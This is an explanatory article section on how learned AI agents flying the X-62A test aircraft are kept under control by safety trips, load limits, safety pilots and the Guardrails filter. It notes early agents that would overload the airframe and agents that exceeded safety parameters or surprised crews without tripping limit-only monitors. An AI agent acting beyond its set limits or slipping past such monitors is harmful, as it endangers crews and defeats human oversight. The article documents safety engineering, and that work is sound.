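Cooling plants change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, but a fighter aircraft can get into danger within seconds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a project to develop learned agents for air combat. The agents first flew the X-62A VISTA in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls.

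The aircraft's main protection dates from the late 1990s and resembles the Simplex architecture. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The pilot takes over an aircraft already recovering, which avoids much of the difficulty of stepping in during a failing manoeuvre. The school left this system unchanged for the learned agents. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that no test carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

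In early simulations, the agents consistently beat human pilots, but no rule kept them from overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added limits on structural load before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A dogfought F-16s flown by human pilots and came within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot could have done little about a sudden fault at close range.

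Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent during the dogfights, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over flying. Neither gives the number of automatic safety trips. Officials declined to say how often the agents won, so there is also no public comparison of performance. If the agents stayed away from the limits, the flights barely tested the safety trips, though they are still good evidence about the agents.

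In *Autonomy for the World*, the contractor Shield AI reports that early agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The new training changed what the agent proposed, whereas the safety trips limit how the aircraft acts on any proposal.

#### Flights in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, students at the school tested agents trained to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights with at least five agents, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, the individual trials within a flight. The crew took over when the agent had dodged the missile, the missile had hit, or the agent exceeded safety parameters. Only the last is a safety intervention, and neither account reports how often it happened.

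In one case, the crew expected a left turn, but the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted them out of their seats. Aerospace America does not report that this unusual manoeuvre broke a limit. An agent can therefore surprise its crew without triggering a monitor that checks only limits.

In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of failed attempts or interventions. A parallel project tested new safety rules meant to keep another supplier's agent within limits set by the operator. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describe the test but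 do not report how well the rules worked.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

The clearest flight evidence about limits comes from tests without a learned agent. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a safety filter on the X-62A and had a human pilot try to defeat it (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

Their filter, Guardrails, combines a recoverable set with a changing share. It repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin to any limit during this simulated turn, $h$, then sets the pilot's share of the command:

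$$\lambda = 1 - e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how close to a limit the filter starts to act. With $\beta = 1$, the pilot has 95% of the command at a margin of 3, 63% at a margin of 1, and none at zero, where the fallback has full control. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the recoverable set stays in it, whatever the pilot commands. The proof applies to their model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind.

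In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a 22,700-foot ceiling and then descend below an 18,700-foot floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In other tests, the filter turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot steered towards it, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points, flown over five flights, as successes.

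These tests recorded both the pilot's demands and the commands that Guardrails computed, so they show the filter overruling commands meant to break the limits. They also show its weaknesses:

- The load on the pilot exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g, because the filter capped the command and the aircraft overshot it.
- The aircraft bounced gently up and down near an altitude limit as the pilot's share fluctuated.
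- In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

Even if the tests were independent, fourteen successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise learned agents too, but a learned agent might approach the limits in ways the pilot did not try.

F-16s flown by human pilots in ordinary service carry an automatic collision avoidance system that predicts a crash into the ground, levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up. Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the system had saved a number of lives. The public accounts of learned agents flying the X-62A describe no case in which such a system prevented a crash.

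### Guidance from aviation regulators

Civil aviation regulators are still deciding what evidence to require for learned components. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, review guidance published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024 and 2026 and by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, along with a joint industry standard still in development. They find a common pattern in which an independently designed monitor checks the learned component, hard constraints limit it, and a person supervises. They describe the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps, not a certification regime, so following them is not enough to get an aircraft approved.

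Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that sells a system built on this pattern, so they have a reason to emphasize it. Their argument for an independent monitor is still sound, because a network can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. For the same reason, Google's removal of low-confidence actions would not be enough without the separate on-site check.

The FAA has been cautious in its own use of AI. In September 2026 it introduced an airspace management system that uses AI to support existing traffic management, while human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.
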